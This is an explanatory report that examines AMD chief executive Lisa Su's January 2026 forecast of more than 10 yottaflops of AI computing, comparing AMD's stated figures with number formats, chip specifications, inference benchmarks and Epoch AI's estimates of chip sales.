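# Lisa Su's January 2026 forecast of yottaflop-scale AI computing

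## What Lisa Su said in January 2026

Lisa Su is chair and chief executive of Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), a California company that designs processors for personal computers, game consoles, servers and AI data centers. On 5 January 2026, she gave the opening keynote at CES, the annual technology trade show in Las Vegas. She said the world needs to increase its AI computing capacity a hundredfold within five years, to more than 10 yottaflops. She also said the number of active AI users would grow from over a billion to more than five billion. Su was also describing her own company's market, since AMD sells the hardware that such an expansion would require.

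Su joined AMD in 2012 and became chief executive in 2014, according to Stratechery's *An Interview with AMD CEO Lisa Su About Solving Hard Problems*. AMD had trailed Intel for decades, but under Su it has taken a growing share of the server market from Intel, and it now competes with Nvidia in chips for AI data centers. Nvidia is still well ahead in that market. Outlook Business' *AMD sees compute mkt zooming to USD 2 trillion by 2030*, from July 2026, calls it AMD's "bigger rival", and Constellation Research's *AMD previews Instinct MI500 GPUs, physical AI, Helios integrated racks* (2026) describes the keynote as an effort to position AMD as a counterweight. But AMD's data center revenue almost doubled in a year to $8.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Kovar's *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (2026), though that figure includes ordinary server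 processors as well as AI chips.

Engineers measure the speed of AI hardware in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), which is roughly the number of additions and multiplications a machine can do each second on numbers that may have fractional parts. Company statements usually write this unit as "flops". An exaflop is 10^18 FLOP/s, a zettaflop 10^21 and a yottaflop 10^24, each a thousand times the one before. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models. The best-known kind is the graphics processor (GPU), which Nvidia and AMD sell.

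These chips are used for training, which builds a model from data, and inference, which runs the finished model to answer requests. Language models read and write text in tokens, each a short word or part of one. People in the industry use token counts as a rough gauge of how much inference is happening, though the number of tokens per request varies widely. Amit Jain, who runs the video-generation company Luma AI, told the same CES audience that a chatbot's answer takes about 200 to 300 tokens and a ten-second video about 100,000.

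### The keynote of 5 January

Su began by saying that the number of people using AI had grown from a million to more than a billion "active users" since the launch of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, a milestone that she said took the internet decades. She then gave her forecast, as transcribed in Rev's *AMD at CES 2026* (2026): "We see the adoption of AI growing to over five billion active users." She attached no date to the five billion in that sentence. She also did not say how recently a person must have used AI to count as active, which matters because far more people use a service once a month than every day.

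Su then turned to computing capacity, describing a "huge surge in demand in the global compute infrastructure", from about one zettaflop in 2022 to more than 100 in 2025. That phrase mixes demand with infrastructure, and the confusion gets worse later. She said this capacity was not nearly enough, and that to bring AI everywhere, "we need to increase the world's compute capacity another hundred times", to more than 10 yottaflops over the next five years. Su asked for a show of hands from those who knew what a yottaflop was, then explained that it is a one followed by 24 zeros. She said that 10 yottaflops would be 10,000 times the capacity of 2022, and that nothing like it had ever happened in the history of computing.

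Su's figures imply that growth in computing capacity will slow quite sharply, which is slightly different from the impression she gave on stage. The hundredfold rise from 2022 to 2025 means capacity multiplied by about 4.6 each year, compared with about 2.5 each year for the forecast hundredfold rise over five years. Growth would still be from a large base, and about 99% of the capacity in use at the end of those five years would be new.

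User growth also explains less of the hundredfold increase in capacity than the order of Su's speech suggests. If users multiply by five and capacity by a hundred, capacity per user has to multiply by twenty, from about 100 trillion FLOP/s to about 2,000 trillion. Most of Su's forecast therefore depends on each person using far more computation than today, through longer reasoning, video, or software agents that work unattended. Capacity could fall far short of 10 yottaflops even if AI reaches five billion users on time.

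Su gave two reasons for expecting more computation, each with a chart. The computing needed to train the leading models had grown more than fourfold every year for a decade, and the number of tokens had grown a hundredfold in two years. Both trends are much faster than the growth she forecast. Over five years, fourfold annual growth comes to about a thousandfold, and a hundredfold every two years comes to 100,000-fold.

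But neither trend measures the number of chips. The training chart tracks the total operations used to build one model, and a developer can raise that total by running the same chips for longer or by giving one model a bigger share of them. The number of tokens can also grow without new hardware when engineers find more efficient ways to produce them. I think the two charts are good evidence that AI computing is growing but weak evidence for any particular multiple, and Su offered no calculation that leads from them to a hundredfold increase.

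Right after the charts, Su presented Helios, a rack-sized system that joins 72 of AMD's new MI455X chips. AMD had built it for what she called the "yotta scale AI era".

### Brockman's wish

Su then brought on Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, and teased him for asking for more compute every time they meet. Brockman attributed the demand to agents. People used to ask a model a question and get an answer, he said, but now they ask it to write software. The model works for minutes or hours, and one developer can have ten such jobs running at once. Ideally, he said, everyone in the world would have their own GPU "running in the background". That would take billions of GPUs, he added, and "No one has a plan to build that kind of scale."

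Brockman's wish would take far more computing than Su forecast. In slides from a July product event, AMD (2026) rated one MI455X chip at 20 or 40 petaflops (a petaflop is 10^15 FLOP/s), depending on how many bits the chip uses for each number. Ten yottaflops shared among five billion users is 2 petaflops each, which is a tenth or a twentieth of a chip. Giving each user a whole chip would take 100 or 200 yottaflops.

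Su later asked Brockman the sceptics' question of whether the demand is really there. He answered that OpenAI had tripled its compute every year for the past couple of years and tripled its revenue as well, and that its teams have "a big fight internally over compute" whenever they want to release something. Tripling every year for five years would be a 243-fold increase, so the world would exceed Su's hundredfold if it kept to OpenAI's recent pace. But OpenAI is only one company, and it is growing unusually fast. It is also AMD's customer. *AMD Advancing AI 2026* (Burke, 2026) lists a commitment from OpenAI for up to six gigawatts of AMD computing (the industry often measures such deals by the electric power the chips draw). Brockman's account is useful first-hand evidence of a shortage inside OpenAI, but it doesn't show how much computing the rest of the world will want to buy.

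### The Fox Business interview

The next day, 6 January, Su spoke to Liz Claman of Fox Business at the show. She described current demand without giving a figure: "The demand for AI is just incredible. It's going through the roof" (Fox Business, *AMD CEO says AI demand is 'going through the roof'*, 2026).

On price, the article quotes only Su's phrase "tens of thousands of dollars", which it applies to one of AMD's top AI chips, and she gives no exact figure. Holding up a chip, she said that "Seventy-two of these go into that huge system", which matches Helios. If "tens of thousands" means between $20,000 and $90,000 per chip, the chips in one rack would cost about $1.4 million to $6.5 million. That range is far too wide for working out what 10 yottaflops would cost.

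### One figure in several versions

AMD and its chief executive stated the computing forecast several times that month, in different words. In addition to the keynote, AMD published a press release on 5 January (AMD, 2026) and a blog post by two of its product marketers on 6 January, *From CES 2026 to Yottaflops* (AMD, 2026). Su also answered questions for a trade magazine's yearly survey of chief executives, published in CRN Asia's *AMD CEO on 'next phase of AI' investments* (2026). Kundu's *AMD CEO Lisa Su says AI isn't a bubble* (2026) summarized what she told reporters at the show.

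| Version | Wording | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Keynote, in Rev | "we need to increase the world's compute capacity", to more than 10 yottaflops | A need |
| Press release, AMD | "a projected 10+ yottaflops in the next five years" | A forecast of capacity |
| Blog, AMD | "well into the tens of yottaflops over the next five years" | A forecast of capacity, and a larger one |
| Survey answer, in CRN Asia | "we expect global compute demand to increase by roughly 100X" | A forecast of demand |
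| News report, Kundu | Su "expects demand to reach 10 yottaflops" | A forecast of demand |

The blog's version differs from the others. "Well into the tens" has to mean at least 20 or 30 yottaflops, which would be growth of two or three hundredfold. But the graphic in the same post reads "10+ YottaFLOPS", and a later heading is about what 10 yottaflops can power, so I think loose writing is more likely than a second forecast. The blog also gives the starting point as "nearly 100" zettaflops, while Su said more than 100.

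The last column of the table matters more, because one of these claims can be true without the others. A need depends on a purpose, which for Su was AI everywhere. If the world ends up with less computing than that takes, she can say that the need went unmet, so nothing that happens by 2031 could show her to be wrong. A forecast of demand is about how much computing customers will want to buy, and it makes little sense without a price, since people want more computing when it is cheap. Order books, waiting lists and rental prices are evidence for or against it. A forecast of capacity is about how many chips will exist and how fast they will be. Meeting it requires someone to manufacture the chips, pay for them and find electricity to run them, and an outsider can eventually count them.

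If the world has four yottaflops in January 2031, with every chip sold out and rental prices rising, the press release's capacity forecast would be wrong. Su's demand forecast to the trade magazine might well be right, and nothing would contradict what she said on stage. If there are instead 10 yottaflops in half-empty data centers, the capacity forecast would be right and the demand forecast wrong. Brockman's GPU for every person is an extreme example of a wish rather than a forecast, and he said himself that there was no plan for it.

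AMD's press release forecasts that global computing capacity will grow from 100 zettaflops to more than 10 yottaflops by about January 2031. This version of the forecast is the most worth testing because it includes a starting point, a quantity and a deadline.

The date missing from the user forecast is on the company's slides. AMD (2026) titled its adoption slide "5 Billion People Using AI Daily Within 5 Years". Asia Electronics Industry's *AMD Eyes Yotta-Scale Compute to Enable AI Everywhere* (2026) also gave the next five years as the deadline for reaching five billion, and Kundu attributed the five-year forecast to an interview Su gave Bloomberg at the show.

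But the slide also has the word "daily", which Su did not use in the keynote sentence and which makes the claim much stronger. It describes the five billion only as "active". By May, Su was making the stronger claim. In *AMD CEO Predicts AI User Boom Over Next Five Years*, Lv and Zheng reported a speech in Shanghai in which she forecast five billion daily users by 2030, up from over a billion in 2025 and a million in 2020. At CES she had dated the million users to the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022.

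Other reports departed further from what Su said. TechRadar's *AMD CEO welcomes us to the "YottaScale era"* (2026) changed "more than" 10 yottaflops to "up to" 10. Quartr's *AMD (AMD) CES 2026 Keynote summary* (2026) gives 2027 as the end date for the 10,000-fold growth since 2022, three or four years before Su's date.

### Where the figures come from

AMD gave no source for its claims about the world's zettaflops, the billion users, the training trend or the tokens. The endnotes to its slides are detailed only about the company's products. For a comparison of two small AI computers, they include the test question (how long a ball takes to fall from ten meters), and for the statement that AMD powers over a billion gamers and creators, they cite the company's chip shipments since 2008.

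The press release has two footnotes, both about AMD chips. AMD's web page for the event (AMD, 2026) footnotes only product comparisons, and the blog post describes the charts without citing any data. AMD updated both trends in its July slides, again without a source, to fivefold growth a year for training and 158-fold growth in two years for monthly tokens. The text of those slides has no yottaflop figure.

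The press release ends with a legal warning that it contains forward-looking statements, including "expected future AI demand". A 1995 US law gives companies some protection from investors' lawsuits over failed predictions if they label the predictions this way and name the risks. AMD also disclaimed any duty to update the statements. Legally, the forecast is an expectation that AMD does not guarantee. Nearly every listed American company prints a similar warning, so it doesn't indicate that AMD privately doubts the forecast.

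The lack of a stated method is a bigger problem, because "the world's compute capacity" could mean several things. Right after giving the 10-yottaflop figure, Su said that AI must be "in every compute platform", including personal computers and machines such as robots, and the bloggers wrote that yottascale AI "cannot live in one place". The total may or may not, then, include laptops as well as data centers. AMD also did not say whether it added up the speeds on specification sheets or the lower speeds that chips reach on real work, or how many bits per number it assumed. On the MI455X, the number of bits alone changes the answer by a factor of two.

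## What a yottaflop measures

A figure in yottaflops counts every arithmetic operation equally, even though multiplying two 64-bit numbers takes far more circuitry than multiplying two 4-bit numbers. Without a stated number format, "10 yottaflops" could mean 250 million of AMD's newest chips or two billion.

### Number formats and sparsity

A computer stores a floating-point number as a sign, an exponent that sets its rough size, and a fraction that holds its digits. The standard 64-bit format has 52 bits for the fraction, enough for about 16 decimal digits. The usual 4-bit format has one bit for the fraction and can represent only 15 different values, from −6 to 6. Engineers make this usable by storing numbers in small blocks, each with its own scaling factor. Language models still work well with such coarse numbers, partly because each result is a sum of thousands of products, in which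 many of the rounding errors cancel. A climate simulation usually needs much more precision because its errors can build up from one time step to the next.

Multipliers for short numbers take up less silicon, so designers can fit more of them on a chip. AMD gives these peak speeds for the MI455X, which it launched in July 2026. The last column shows 10 yottaflops divided by each speed.

| Number format | Peak speed (petaflops) | Peak with sparsity | Chips for 10 yottaflops |
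|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 0.005 | Not listed | 2 trillion |
| 16-bit | 5 | 10.1 | 2 billion, or 1 billion with sparsity |
| 8-bit | 20.1 | Not listed | 498 million |
| 4-bit | 40.3 | Not listed | 248 million |

With sparsity, a developer sets some of a model's numbers to zero in a regular pattern, usually two in every four, and the chip skips the multiplications that use them. Multiplying by zero adds nothing to a sum, so the chip gets the same result in half the time. Manufacturers count the skipped operations as if the chip had performed them, which doubles the advertised speed. Only models that developers have pruned to fit the pattern get this speedup, and few large language models are built that way. AMD lists a sparse speed for the MI455X only for 16-bit formats and 8-bit whole numbers. Its 4-bit and 8-bit floating-point speeds are "dense" figures, which don't count skipped operations.

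Some published figures are less clearly labeled. Tom's Hardware lists Nvidia's competing Rubin chip at 35 petaflops for dense 4-bit work, while Jon Peddie Research, a firm of graphics-chip analysts, gives Nvidia's claim as 50. The higher figure probably counts operations that the chip skips. At 35 petaflops, Rubin is slower than AMD's chip, and 10 yottaflops would take about 286 million Rubin chips. At 50 petaflops, Rubin is faster than AMD's chip, and the total would be 200 million.

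Even Tom's Hardware, a specialist publication, seems to have compared a sparse speed for AMD's previous chip, the MI355X, with a dense speed for the new one, which makes AMD's improvement look half as big as it was. It gives the MI355X an 8-bit peak of 10 petaflops. HMC Tech's *AMD Instinct MI355X Full Specs* lists 5 petaflops, and 10 only with sparsity. Jon Peddie Research says 8-bit speed rose fourfold between the two chips, which fits the lower figure.

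AMD and Nvidia also use different 4-bit formats, which scale blocks of numbers differently, and StorageReview advises readers to treat both companies' figures as advertised peaks. A world total that adds AMD's 4-bit petaflops to Nvidia's therefore combines slightly different quantities, though this matters much less than mixing 4-bit speeds with 16-bit ones.

### Millions of Frontiers

In a blog post published the day after the keynote, AMD's marketers compared yottascale computing with the Frontier supercomputer without accounting for number format. They wrote that yottascale computing would require "the equivalent of millions of today's Frontier exaflop-class supercomputers". Frontier is at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee and uses AMD chips. In 2022 it became the first machine on the TOP500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers to pass one exaflop. The comparison appears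 to simply divide 10 yottaflops, or 10 million exaflops, by Frontier's speed of roughly one exaflop.

The TOP500 ranks machines by how fast they solve a huge system of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. Frontier's exaflop is therefore a 64-bit speed that its operators measured on a real calculation. Totals for AI computing normally add up the peak speeds listed on specification sheets for arithmetic in 16 bits or fewer.

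AMD's Helios rack, which has 72 chips, has a 4-bit peak of 2.9 exaflops, or nearly three Frontiers by the bloggers' method. Its 64-bit peak is 0.36 petaflops, so it would take about 2,800 racks to reach one exaflop. If the world had 10 yottaflops of 4-bit computing, all of it in MI455X chips, their combined 64-bit speed would equal only about 1,200 Frontiers.

That comparison puts the MI455X at a disadvantage, because AMD designed it for AI and gave it very little 64-bit hardware. AMD sells a sister chip, the MI430X, for scientific work. A more generous comparison counts Frontier's performance at low precision. Its 37,632 older AMD chips each have a 16-bit peak of 383 teraflops, for a total of about 14 exaflops. Ten yottaflops would then equal about 700,000 Frontiers. The bloggers arrived at millions only by treating a 64-bit operation and an AI operation as the same thing.

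### Growth rates

The growth rate AMD is predicting also depends on the number format. Its forecast of 2.5-fold growth a year means that computing doubles every nine months. From 2022 to 2025, computing grew 4.6-fold a year, doubling every five and a half months. If that earlier pace continued, the world would reach 10 yottaflops by about January 2029 and 215 yottaflops by January 2031, more than 20 times AMD's forecast.

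If the world's AI computing capacity grew steadily by a factor of 2.5 a year from 100 zettaflops in January 2026, it would reach about 250 zettaflops in January 2027, 630 in 2028, 1.6 yottaflops in 2029, 4 in 2030 and 10 in 2031. The world would have to add 6 of the 10 yottaflops in the final year. The forecast is therefore hard to judge early, because a nine-month delay that year would leave the world with half the predicted total.

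Some of this growth could come from a change of number format rather than from more hardware. If AMD counted its 100 zettaflops at 8 bits and someone counts the 2031 total at 4 bits, the change alone will double the figure for chips like the MI455X. The remaining fiftyfold increase would require growth of only 2.2 times a year. The same problem may affect AMD's figures for past growth. Most AI chips in use in 2022 had no 8-bit floating-point mode, and 4-bit modes came later, so rating each year's chips at their fastest format shows more growth than rating them all at 16 bits. AMD has not said which method it used.

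The research organization Epoch AI avoids this by rating every chip at 8 bits. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. In 2023 it grew at a roughly sixfold annual rate, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. By Epoch AI's measure, the slowdown in AMD's forecast has already happened, and AMD is in effect predicting that the growth rate since 2024 will last five more years.

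Epoch AI's rate is for new chips, while AMD's forecast is for all chips in existence. The two growth rates can differ for a while, but if sales keep multiplying by 2.5 each year, the total will come to grow at nearly the same rate, because each year's additions will soon exceed all the earlier chips combined.

### Racks and chips

In its January press release, AMD said Helios delivers "up to 3 AI exaflops" per rack but didn't name a number format. Futurum's *AMD Helios Reaches Parity with Vera Rubin NVL72* gives the peak as 2.9 exaflops at 4 bits and 1.4 at 8, which matches 72 times the speed of a single chip. AMD's "AI exaflops" are therefore 4-bit exaflops, with 2.9 rounded up to 3.

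Reaching 10 yottaflops would take about 3.4 million Helios racks at 2.9 exaflops each, containing 248 million MI455X chips. At 8-bit precision, it would take twice as many, or 6.9 million racks and almost 500 million chips. These figures are conversions into familiar hardware, not estimates of what anyone will build, because most chips in use in 2031 will be newer and many will come from AMD's rivals.

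Newer chips will probably be much faster, and on the steady path above, companies would install 60% of the final capacity in the last year and 84% in the last two. If the typical new chip in 2026 matches the MI455X at 4 bits and each later year's chip is twice as fast as the one before, the five years' additions come to about 31 million chips instead of 248 million. If chips get only 50% faster each year, the total is about 68 million. The buildout's cost and electricity use depend heavily on how fast chips improve, which the 10-yottaflop figure doesn't specify.

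AMD's chips have improved quickly, especially at low precision. From the MI355X to the MI455X, peak 4-bit performance rose fourfold, from 10 petaflops to 40, while peak 16-bit performance only doubled, from 2.5 to 5. Much of the 4-bit gain came from giving more of the chip to low-precision arithmetic, which leaves little room for further gains of this kind. Researchers have built models with fewer than four bits per number, but each bit removed halves the number of available values. Future gains will have to come mostly from more silicon and better manufacturing, which are slower and more expensive.

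In its January press release, AMD claimed "up to a 1,000x increase in AI performance" for its next chips, the MI500 series planned for 2027, over its MI300X chips from 2023. That seems far faster than a yearly doubling. If the claim is about single chips, 10 yottaflops would look easy to reach. The MI300X has an 8-bit peak of about 2.6 petaflops, so a chip a thousand times as fast would reach 2.6 exaflops, and fewer than four million of them would be enough.

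In a footnote, AMD says it compared the projected peak of a rack of MI500 chips with that of an MI300X "platform". A platform is a circuit board that holds up to eight chips, as AMD's *A New Standard in AI Performance* explains for the MI325X, a later chip that fits the same systems. AMD has not said how many MI500 chips are in the rack. Tom's Hardware's *AMD preps Mega Pod with 256 Instinct MI500 AI GPUs, Verano CPUs* reported a leaked plan from the research firm SemiAnalysis that puts 256 of the chips in three linked racks.

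If AMD's comparison uses that system, the increase from 8 chips to 256 accounts for a factor of 32. The MI300X has no 4-bit mode, so AMD probably compared 4-bit speed on the new chips with 8-bit speed on the old ones, which accounts for another factor of two. That leaves a factor of about 16 for the improvement in a single chip at the same format over four years. This is still a very good result, equivalent to doubling every year. But each chip would have a 4-bit peak of about 80 petaflops, and 10 yottaflops would take over 120 million of them.

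This breakdown could be wrong, because it relies on a leaked plan that Tom's Hardware notes may change. If the rack held 72 chips, the gain per chip would have to be much larger. In either case, AMD counted the gain from adding chips as if it came from a faster chip. Its earlier claim that an MI355X platform has up to four times the peak of an MI300X platform was fairer because both hold eight chips, though AMD attributes that gain partly to "supported precision formats".

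### Peak and delivered performance

All these figures are peaks, which no useful program sustains. A manufacturer calculates a peak by multiplying the number of arithmetic units by the clock speed. The MI455X has 256 processing blocks and a clock that ticks 2.4 billion times a second, so its peak of 40.3 petaflops requires every block to finish 65,536 operations on every tick.

The main obstacle is memory. A chip has to fetch numbers before it can multiply them, and AMD rates the MI455X's memory at 23.3 terabytes a second. A 4-bit number takes half a byte, so about 47 trillion numbers arrive each second. To run at its peak speed, the chip would have to use each one in about 865 operations. But when a language model writes one token for one user, the chip performs two operations, a multiplication and an addition, with each of the model's numbers. A chip serving a single user would therefore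 run at about 0.2% of its peak.

Operators get around this by serving many users together. The chip fetches a number once and uses it for every request in the batch, and about 430 requests would in principle keep the arithmetic units fully occupied. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* recommends this kind of calculation, known as roofline analysis, to find out whether memory or arithmetic is limiting a system. Training uses the hardware better because it processes a lot of text at once, but when Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model in 2024, it still got only about 40% of its chips' 16-bit peak.

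Large batches make each user wait longer. On 23 November 2026 the industry consortium MLCommons published test results for Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 Rubin chips. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) highlights two of them. With 1,536 requests at a time, the system produced about 48,900 tokens a second, but each user got only 32 a second, and one in ten waited more than nine seconds for the first token. With five requests at a time, the total was only 804 tokens a second, but each user got 161 a second, and nine in ten saw the first token within a fifth of a second. The same class of hardware, with the same peak in flops, produced 61 times as many tokens per second in the first setting as in the second.

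Better software can also make a chip deliver more tokens, even a year after its purchase, without changing its peak flops. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) describes a benchmark that runs continuously across hundreds of chips, because a single measurement goes out of date.

Agents place heavier demands on hardware than chatbots do. A model stores intermediate results for all the text so far in what engineers call the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to reprocess that text for each new token. Each conversation needs its own cache, so conversations processed in a batch can't share it the way they share the model's weights. An agent that works for an hour builds up a very long conversation, and therefore a large cache. While developing a benchmark for agents, SemiAnalysis found that these caches strain the chip's fast memory and that operators have to move them to slower memory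 or to other chips. The links between chips then become as important as the arithmetic.

A benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis suggests how large the effect is. It measures how many agents a system can serve per megawatt of electricity while each gets at least 20 tokens a second. Forkast reports 91,507 for a rack of 72 Nvidia GB300 chips and 3,551 for a server with eight of AMD's MI355X chips, a 26-fold difference. Yet Nvidia rates each GB300 at about 15 petaflops for dense 4-bit work, only 50% more than the MI355X, and the two chips draw similar power. Artificial Analysis put the AMD system together itself, so AMD's engineers might have got more out of it, but tuning is unlikely to explain most of a gap that large. A more likely reason is that 72 closely linked chips can share an agent's workload in ways that eight cannot.

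### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

On 9 November 2026, Epoch AI introduced the Inference Performance Index, which compares chips by their memory and the communication between them as well as by their FLOP/s (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). The index measures a chip's inference performance relative to one GB300, in units called GB300-equivalents. Bogaart and colleagues explain that inference performance can improve much more than raw speed does.

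In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li then applied the index to Epoch AI's data on chip sales and found that capacity for agent-style inference grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity measured by 8-bit peak speed grew 2.6 times. Companies were buying chips whose memory and links had improved faster than their arithmetic speed. The 4.6 figure happens to match AMD's growth rate for 2022 to 2025, but the two measure different things.

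This makes Su's forecast of a hundredfold increase harder to interpret. She argued that the world needs a hundred times more computing largely because of inference and agents. At the rates Li found, agent capacity would grow almost a hundredfold in three years, while peak 8-bit computing would grow only about 18-fold, from AMD's starting point of 100 zettaflops to less than 2 yottaflops. The world could therefore get the hundredfold increase in useful work that Su described with about a fifth of the flops she forecast.

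Li's comparison covers one year, in which buyers were moving from servers with eight chips to racks with 72, and a jump like that is hard to repeat every year. Any index also has to assume a particular mix of work. *Heterogeneous Computing*, a paper from January 2026, points out that the balance between arithmetic and memory varies substantially with the model and the task, with examples including chatbots and agents that operate a computer. A chip that scores well on one task may do poorly on another. Training depends more on arithmetic, so the old count in flops is still a reasonable guide there.

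## What chip sales show about the world's AI computing capacity

Most AI chip makers don't publish how many chips they sell, so anyone checking AMD's figure of 100 zettaflops for 2025 has to estimate sales from other evidence. Epoch AI has made the most detailed estimate. It released a database of chip sales on 8 January 2026, three days after Su's keynote, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The initial total was more than 15 million H100-equivalents, and it rose to about 20 million once the figures for late 2025 were complete. That is roughly 40 zettaflops, well below AMD's figure.

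### From revenue to chips

An H100-equivalent is the peak 8-bit speed of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives that speed as 1,979 teraflops, or about 2 petaflops, counting only dense operations. Google's TPU v7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million TPU v7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the total, and its revenue is the best evidence available. The company reports its sales of AI computing hardware every quarter. Epoch AI subtracts a few percent for software and cloud services, splits the rest among chip models using what Nvidia's executives tell investors, and divides each model's revenue by an estimated average price to estimate how many chips were sold.

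For example, Nvidia took in about $11 billion from its new Blackwell chips in the quarter that ended in January 2025. At about $37,000 each, that is nearly 300,000 chips. Two of the three months fell in 2024, so about 200,000 of the chips belong to that year. A Blackwell chip is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, which makes 500,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's own estimate, from a fuller version of this calculation, is 508,000, with a 90% interval of 434,000 to 593,000. (A 90% interval is a range that the estimators think has a 90% chance of containing the true number.)

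Prices are the weakest part of this method, because large customers negotiate them privately, but figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, allow a check on the results. He said that by October 2025 the company had shipped four million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and three million Blackwells, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. If Huang's numbers are right, the model counts too many of the slower Hoppers and too few of the faster Blackwells, and so underestimates Nvidia's capacity by almost 0.9 million H100-equivalents, about 5% of the world total at the time.

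Google's chips have no market price, since Google designs them for itself and buys them through the chip company Broadcom. Epoch AI estimates that Google spent about $12 billion on them in 2025, by taking Broadcom's AI revenue and subtracting networking equipment and sales to other customers. To estimate the price of each chip, it adds up the cost of the silicon, memory and packaging, then adds Broadcom's profit margin of around 60%. By this estimate, Google's v6e chip costs $1,600 to $1,900 to make, and Google pays about $4,100 for it.

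Such estimates can be far off. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, relying partly on evidence about Amazon's data centers. In February, Amazon disclosed that it had 1.4 million. The estimate was 1.8 times the actual number, but a Trainium2 is only two-thirds as fast as an H100, so the error was less than 4% of the world's total AI computing capacity.

For Huawei, Epoch AI relies on other analysts' estimates, which vary widely. The US Commerce Department estimated that Huawei made 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while Epoch AI settled on about 800,000. Even the higher number adds only about half a million H100-equivalents.

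AMD's AI chip sales are among the harder ones to measure because the company reports them together with sales of ordinary server processors. Epoch AI's table lists about 470,000 H100-equivalents for AMD in the first nine months of 2025, or 5% of the total for all tracked companies, so AMD's forecast is mostly about chips that other companies will make.

In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of the 90% intervals for a single chip in a single quarter span a factor of two, or about 1.5 in either direction. The world total should be more accurate, because an overestimate for one chip can offset an underestimate for another. Some errors won't cancel, though. An error in the assumed price of Blackwell chips, for example, would skew the estimates for every quarter since late 2024 in the same direction.

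### What the count leaves out

The database leaves out some makers of AI chips, including Meta, Microsoft, Intel and start-ups such as Cerebras and Groq. Epoch AI thinks the missing chips account for less than 10% of the world's capacity, partly because any company on AMD's scale would be hard to miss. Including them would raise the total to at most 22 million H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI also doesn't subtract chips that their owners have retired. This makes little difference because most of the chips are recent. The database's chips from 2022 and 2023 add up to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, so removing all of them would lower the total by only 8%.

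The delay between selling a chip and switching it on matters more. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. But Nvidia may record a sale when a server manufacturer buys the chip, some time before it reaches a data center. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if the delay was one quarter, or about 12 million if it was two. Those figures equal 32 and 24 zettaflops. AMD's phrase "compute capacity" could refer to chips sold or chips running, but counting only running chips puts the total even further below AMD's figure of 100 zettaflops.

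One estimate from outside Epoch AI is close to 20 million. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a 2025 scenario about the future of AI, estimates 18 million H100-equivalents available in 2025. This estimate isn't fully independent, because it uses Epoch AI's trend for improvements in chip efficiency. For 2023, it gives 4 million, more than twice Epoch AI's total, and the older chips and smaller makers missing from the database can explain only part of that gap.

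Electricity use offers a rougher check. OpenAI disclosed that it was using 1.9 gigawatts of data center capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. At the same ratio, 20 million H100-equivalents would need about 22 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated that the chips alone drew over 10 gigawatts, and the rest of a data center roughly doubles that, so the two estimates agree reasonably well.

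### AMD's 100 zettaflops

Could AMD have counted the same chips in a different number format? The table converts the 20 million H100-equivalents into zettaflops in four ways.

| Speeds counted | World total at the end of 2025 (zettaflops) |
|---|---|
| 16-bit | About 20 |
| 8-bit | About 40 |
| 4-bit where a chip has it, otherwise 8-bit | About 65 |
| The same, with every speed doubled for sparsity | About 130 |

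The 65-zettaflop figure comes from counting Nvidia's newest chips separately from the rest. By the end of 2025 Nvidia had sold about 27,000 racks of its GB200 chips and 21,000 of its GB300 chips, with 72 chips in each rack, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). At 4 bits, a GB200 rack has a peak of 720 petaflops and a GB300 rack 1,080, so together the racks supply about 42 zettaflops, compared with about 17 at 8 bits. Nearly all the other chips have no 4-bit floating-point mode, and they add about 22 zettaflops at 8 bits.

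The 130 is an upper limit, because some chips get no speedup from sparsity. AMD's 100 would require sparse speeds for just over half of the capacity, which is plausible if someone at AMD added up the highest speed on each specification sheet. For AMD's 100 to be right without sparsity, Epoch AI's total would have to be too low by a factor of 1.5, which is hard to reconcile with the check against Huang's figures.

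AMD might instead have included personal computers and game consoles. Filling the gap between 40 and 100 zettaflops would take a billion devices at 60 teraflops each, which isn't absurd for machines with good graphics chips. Epoch AI considers consumer devices unimportant, partly because Nvidia gets close to 90% of its revenue from data centers. But revenue is a poor guide to computing capacity, since a gaming chip usually costs much less per operation than a data center chip. AMD's figure for 2022 is better evidence that it left consumer devices out. It put the whole world's total that year at one zettaflop, which a hundred million gaming computers at 10 teraflops each would reach by themselves.

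### One zettaflop in 2022

Epoch AI's listed chip sales for 2022 total about 283,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.56 zettaflops at 8 bits. More than 80% of this was Nvidia's A100 and a version of it for China. The true stock was larger, because the list omits chips sold before 2022, Google chips sold before October of that year, and all chips from Amazon and AMD. Nvidia had been selling the A100 since 2020, so a total of about one zettaflop is plausible.

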